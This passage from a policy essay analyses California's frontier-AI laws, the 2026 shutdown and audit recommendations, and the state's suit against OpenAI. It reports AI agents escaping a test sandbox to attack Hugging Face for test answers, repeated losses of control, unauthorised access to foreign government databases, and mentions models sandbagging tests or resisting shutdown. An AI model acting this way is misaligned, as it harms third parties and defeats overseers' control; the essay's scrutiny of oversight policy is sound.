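SB 53 makes such if-then promises partly enforceable, because developers have to define thresholds, describe the safeguards that follow and obey their own plan. But the company still chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards, and it can weaken either if it publishes a justification. A legislature that wanted a firmer rule could write the dangerous capability and the required response into the law, and let a specialist body choose the tests. It would have to define the capability precisely enough for people to recognise when a model has it, since Casper and colleagues complain that milestones of this kind are too vague for that.

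If-then rules can also fail because a dangerous capability is discovered too late. A company may find it only after publishing the model's weights, or the model may detect the test and underperform on it. The rule must therefore require companies to test before release, and its trigger must be set well below the level at which the harm could occur.

### Laws that expire

A legislator who suspects that a rule is useless can still vote for it if it has a sunset clause, because the rule will lapse unless a later majority renews it.

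In practice, politics can decide whether a temporary law lapses or is renewed. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004, although researchers were still unsure how much it had affected gun violence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, so Congress created a three-year programme in 2002 to share their losses. Congress has extended that programme four times, and it now runs until the end of 2027.

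A sunset clause also removes protection automatically, which is dangerous if the legislature is deadlocked when the date arrives. A milder version requires a vote on whether to keep the law but leaves it in force unless the legislature repeals it. This is safer for the public but less attractive to sceptics.

SB 53 has no expiry date, and its yearly review covers only a few definitions. If a legislature adds an expiry date to a law like Illinois's, it should choose one late enough for members to have evidence from the audits. Illinois's first audits will begin in 2028, so if the law expired at the end of that year, members would have one round of reports at most. An expiry date in 2031 would allow three or four rounds, and members could see whether companies had fixed the faults that the first auditors found.

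## What happened after California's veto, and what does it show?

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom told state officials to study whether developers of the most powerful AI models should have to build in an emergency shutoff, which the bill would have required. In the meantime, California had passed a lighter law, SB 53, and AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The record since the veto allows only a rough check on each side's 2024 predictions, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 required much less of developers.

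| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks experts for advice |
| 17 June 2025 | The experts publish their report |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom orders a review of the state's AI safety laws |
| 16 November 2026 | California's attorney general sues OpenAI |
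| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes its recommendations |

### The incidents and the order

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

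OpenAI and outside researchers then found more cases of the company's agents using websites in ways it hadn't intended. Anthropic and Meta also said their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

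Newsom's order of 18 September responded to these events. It revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*) but didn't yet require companies to do anything. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Besides the shutoff, they were to consider placing independent monitors inside AI companies and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents.

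Neither candidate to succeed Newsom would commit to the governor's proposals that day (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate, won the election in November.

### What the state recommended

The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children.

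Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety plan. The agency wants the state to set minimum standards instead. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to settle which companies the standards cover, since this matters a great deal to start-ups.

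Under SB 813, outside assessors called independent verification organisations would turn the standards into tests. They would check models throughout training, development and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning assessors to companies, as the pollution experiment in Gujarat did. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

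The proposed shutdown power has two stages. Developers would first have to work with the cloud companies whose computers they rent to plan how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model. Independent specialists would regularly test these plans and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger.

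Officials could then order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

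These limits make an abusive or needlessly long shutdown less likely, but officials would still have to decide within hours whether a threat is imminent, using evidence that the company mostly holds. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. The agency accepts that a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, so the power would do little to stop a model whose weights have been published.

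Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state would also be able to cap such research once it created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the agency as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because they fear the danger will become clear too late.

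A standby power can be used only if a set condition is met, so legislators who disagree about the danger could still support it. But "material risk" is a judgement, and the company doing the research will usually know the most about it. Unless the law specifies what evidence would count, officials may argue over whether the condition has been met until it is too late to act.

| Recommendation | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Revived or new? |
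|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut models down | Required | Not required | Revived, with regular outside tests |
| The state can order a shutdown | The attorney general could ask a court | No such power | New |
| Independent assessment | Yearly audit from 2026 | Companies must describe how they use outside assessors | Revived and made continuous |
| Fast incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Revived and made faster |
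| Safety standards set by the state | Developers wrote their own protocols and had to take reasonable care | Developers write their own plans | Mostly new |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | None | None | New |
| Public computing cluster, CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Carried over, with a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for it |

Under the recommendations, the state would control models that pose an unreasonable risk through its standards and, in an emergency, a shutdown order. The recommendations have no direct counterpart to SB 1047's ban on releasing such models.

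*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a collection of favourable comments published by the governor's office. The comments show that safety advocates liked the proposals, but not what opponents think. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's 2025 report and now works for Anthropic, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

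### The suit against OpenAI

Two days before the recommendations came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation.

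According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The complaint also says that agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI and broke into foreign government databases that held health information.

No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

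The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition and on the law of public nuisance, both much older than frontier AI. The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalties would come to:

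80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could also count every customer misled by a false safety claim, which would produce a much larger sum. Under SB 1047, by comparison, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million.

### An outgoing governor in a hurry

Newsom can't enact the recommendations alone. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If it wasn't, he expected the next administration to complete the work, but "five, six months later" (quoted in KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

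Newsom had little time to call a special session. The old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and its unfinished bills died. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought a special session before then was unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

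CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom announced another plan, to issue an order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for laws that legislators hadn't yet passed. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations but didn't name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one to require safety standards and evaluations.

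Becerra has moved closer to Newsom since September. He called the report a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". This firmly commits him on the subjects a law should cover but leaves open how strict each part will be.

### The federal position

The federal government has spent more effort limiting state AI laws than writing its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Newsom's office replied in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025) that the order threatened public protections, including rules on frontier models. An executive order can't repeal a state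 statute, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

After the summer's incidents, the White House turned to a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Like California's recommendations, the accord calls for outside audits, but nobody can enforce it, so a company that fails its audit or never arranges one breaks no law.

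Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models. Scott Wiener may soon be able to vote on that proposal. In November he won the House seat held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, and he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states can exceed.

### Did the feared harm appear?

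Harm on the scale that SB 1047 and SB 53 were written to address has not occurred. SB 1047's threshold was mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. SB 53's is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). The known damage at Hugging Face was far below either threshold.

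SB 1047 covered cyberattacks and serious damage by a model acting with little human oversight, and the July attack was a small example of both. In 2024 business groups called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". That description no longer fits loss of control during tests, though it may still fit mass-casualty weapons, which the incidents provide almost no evidence about.

How far a legislator should change her mind depends on how much more likely such escapes are if the danger is real than if it isn't. If they are five times as likely, to use an invented figure, the odds she gives the danger should rise fivefold. A legislator who started at 5 per cent would move to about 21 per cent, and one who started at 0.1 per cent would move to about 0.5 per cent.

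They would still disagree by a factor of 40, yet both might now vote the same way. In the earlier illustration, a $100 million law was worth passing at once if the chance of a real danger was above 0.33 per cent, and the sceptic's estimate has just passed that threshold. It wouldn't have done so if he thought escapes were only three times as likely when the danger was real. A sceptic could reasonably hold that view, because badly isolated test environments would let capable agents out whether or not those agents could ever cause a catastrophe.

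More than 80 losses of control at one company probably had a few shared causes, such as weak isolation and poor monitoring, so they shouldn't count as 80 separate pieces of evidence about AI.

### Would SB 1047 have changed anything?

SB 1047 would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The bill required developers to assess a model for critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. The state could have argued that testing powerful hacking agents in an insecure environment wasn't reasonable, but a court would have had to decide that after the attack.

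The shutdown requirement did apply during training, and Newsom's critics can point out that he vetoed the same shutoff he now wants. But it might not have helped in July. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Because a shutoff works only if somebody knows when to use it, better monitoring may matter more in the new proposals than a state shutdown power.

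An audit had a better chance of making a difference. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, and an independent auditor might have noticed. But SB 1047's yearly audits would have begun only in January 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July. Auditors would also have checked compliance with the bill, under which reasonable care depended partly on what similar developers did. If Anthropic and Meta had similar weaknesses, OpenAI's could have looked normal.

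The bill's clearest effect would have been to give the state more information. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would also have had to keep unredacted audit reports and show them to the attorney general on request, according to the California Legislature. Lawyers for Attorney General Rob Bonta complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

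All this assumes that SB 1047 would have survived unchanged. Companies or the federal government might have challenged it in court, and legislators might have weakened it before the audits began, much as Colorado legislators delayed their state's AI law. OpenAI might also have secured its tests better because it expected an auditor. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so the evidence doesn't support confident claims that the bill would have stopped the attack or that it would have been useless.

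### Did the reporting duty in SB 53 cover the incidents?

SB 53 probably didn't require developers to report most of the incidents. No catastrophe occurred, and nobody is known to have died or been injured, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident didn't apply. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception.

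It is hard to say whether that clause applies to the Hugging Face attack. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test, but the test was of hacking and wasn't designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. Whether the agents deceived the company or merely did things it wasn't watching for depends on details that lawyers could dispute.

The public can't see whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law (California Legislature). The attorney general's choice of older laws doesn't settle the question either, because California's unfair competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, and lawyers can use it to base claims on violations of other statutes.

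Newsom's officials evidently thought the definition of a reportable incident was too narrow, since the September order included a question about widening it and the November recommendations would widen it. That change matters more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline has no effect on incidents that companies don't have to report or haven't noticed.

Advocates of stronger rules had anticipated part of the problem, and Newsom himself had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In November 2025, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Eight months later, Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about OpenAI's own agents.

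### Did the predicted costs follow?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California, withhold products or stop publishing open models. The evidence on these predictions comes from less than a year under one law, SB 53. The other frontier AI laws that states have passed since, in New York and Illinois, don't start until 2027.

There is no sign so far that SB 53 drove companies away. When Newsom signed it, 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California, but a fair test would need a similar count from after the law took effect. OpenAI is still based in San Francisco, and in November 2026 the attorney general still described the state as home to many of the leading developers. Moving out of California wouldn't by itself exempt a company from the law.

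Open models haven't disappeared either. Nvidia, a California company, published the first of its Nemotron 3 models in December 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. But Nvidia trained the model with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law's rules for frontier models didn't apply to it. Its release is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do with a model large enough to be covered.

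The opponents can also fairly say that their prediction hasn't been tested, because SB 53 lacks the parts of SB 1047 they objected to most: a ban on release, a shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it formalized what many companies were already doing, which is also a reason to expect it to cost them little.

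The first year of SB 53 counts against the claim that any frontier AI law would damage California's industry. It can't show what SB 1047 would have cost, and it gives little guidance on the new recommendations, which are stricter than either bill in several ways. Companies have also invested enormous sums in AI throughout this period, which could hide a moderate cost from SB 53.

### Two years gained or two years lost?

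A defender of the veto can argue that waiting led to better rules and did little harm. In 2024 auditors had no settled standards to apply, and there was no system for deciding who was qualified to be an auditor. California now has laws that begin to deal with the second problem. The November proposals let courts review a shutdown, require officials to use the mildest effective measure, and address AI that builds AI, which SB 1047 didn't mention. They also draw on real incidents, none of which was a catastrophe.

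A critic of the veto can answer that California spent two years returning to shutdown requirements, independent audits and fast incident reports, all of which legislators had approved in August 2024. The experts Newsom appointed after the veto had already recommended outside evaluation in June 2025. The version of SB 53 that still included audits wouldn't have required them until 2030. A series of accidents apparently changed the governor's position, and the state would have learned at least as much from them, probably sooner, with SB 1047 in force.

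Most of the new evidence came from OpenAI's failures and the people who uncovered them, and very little came from the research Newsom had said he was waiting for. The critic therefore explains the source of the evidence better than the defender does. The defender has a stronger case on the details, because the 2026 proposals are more carefully designed. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, legislators could have added many of those details later by amending it.

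Some of Newsom's free-market critics reject both accounts. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* argues that he had already abandoned the evidence standard he set in his veto when he issued a March 2026 executive order, four months before the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incidents may have sped up a change already under way for political reasons. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and his attacks on Trump's AI policy suit a campaign.

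The attack came in July, Newsom issued his order in September, and the legislature could begin serious work in January at the earliest. Even with a governor who wanted to act, six months would pass between the evidence and the first real chance of a law. Anyone who argues for waiting has to assume that there will be at least that much time between the first warning of a serious danger and the disaster.

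None of this by itself makes the veto right or wrong, because a bad decision can turn out well. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people readily forget this. They asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to operate, and the students rated it lower when the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

Suppose there had been a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within two years of the veto. In 19 cases out of 20 there would have been no catastrophe, and the veto would have looked harmless even if the bill had been worth passing. A catastrophe wouldn't have proved the veto wrong either, if the bill had no chance of preventing it.

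It is fairer to judge Newsom on what he knew in September 2024 and what he did with it. He was right that the standards were unsettled, as the head of the federal AI Safety Institute confirmed that December. He had less excuse for waiting until the day he vetoed the bill to commission a study of the evidence. If Wiener's account is correct, the governor's office also didn't engage with Wiener's office while legislators could still change the text, which would have been a mistake even if no AI agent had ever escaped from a test.
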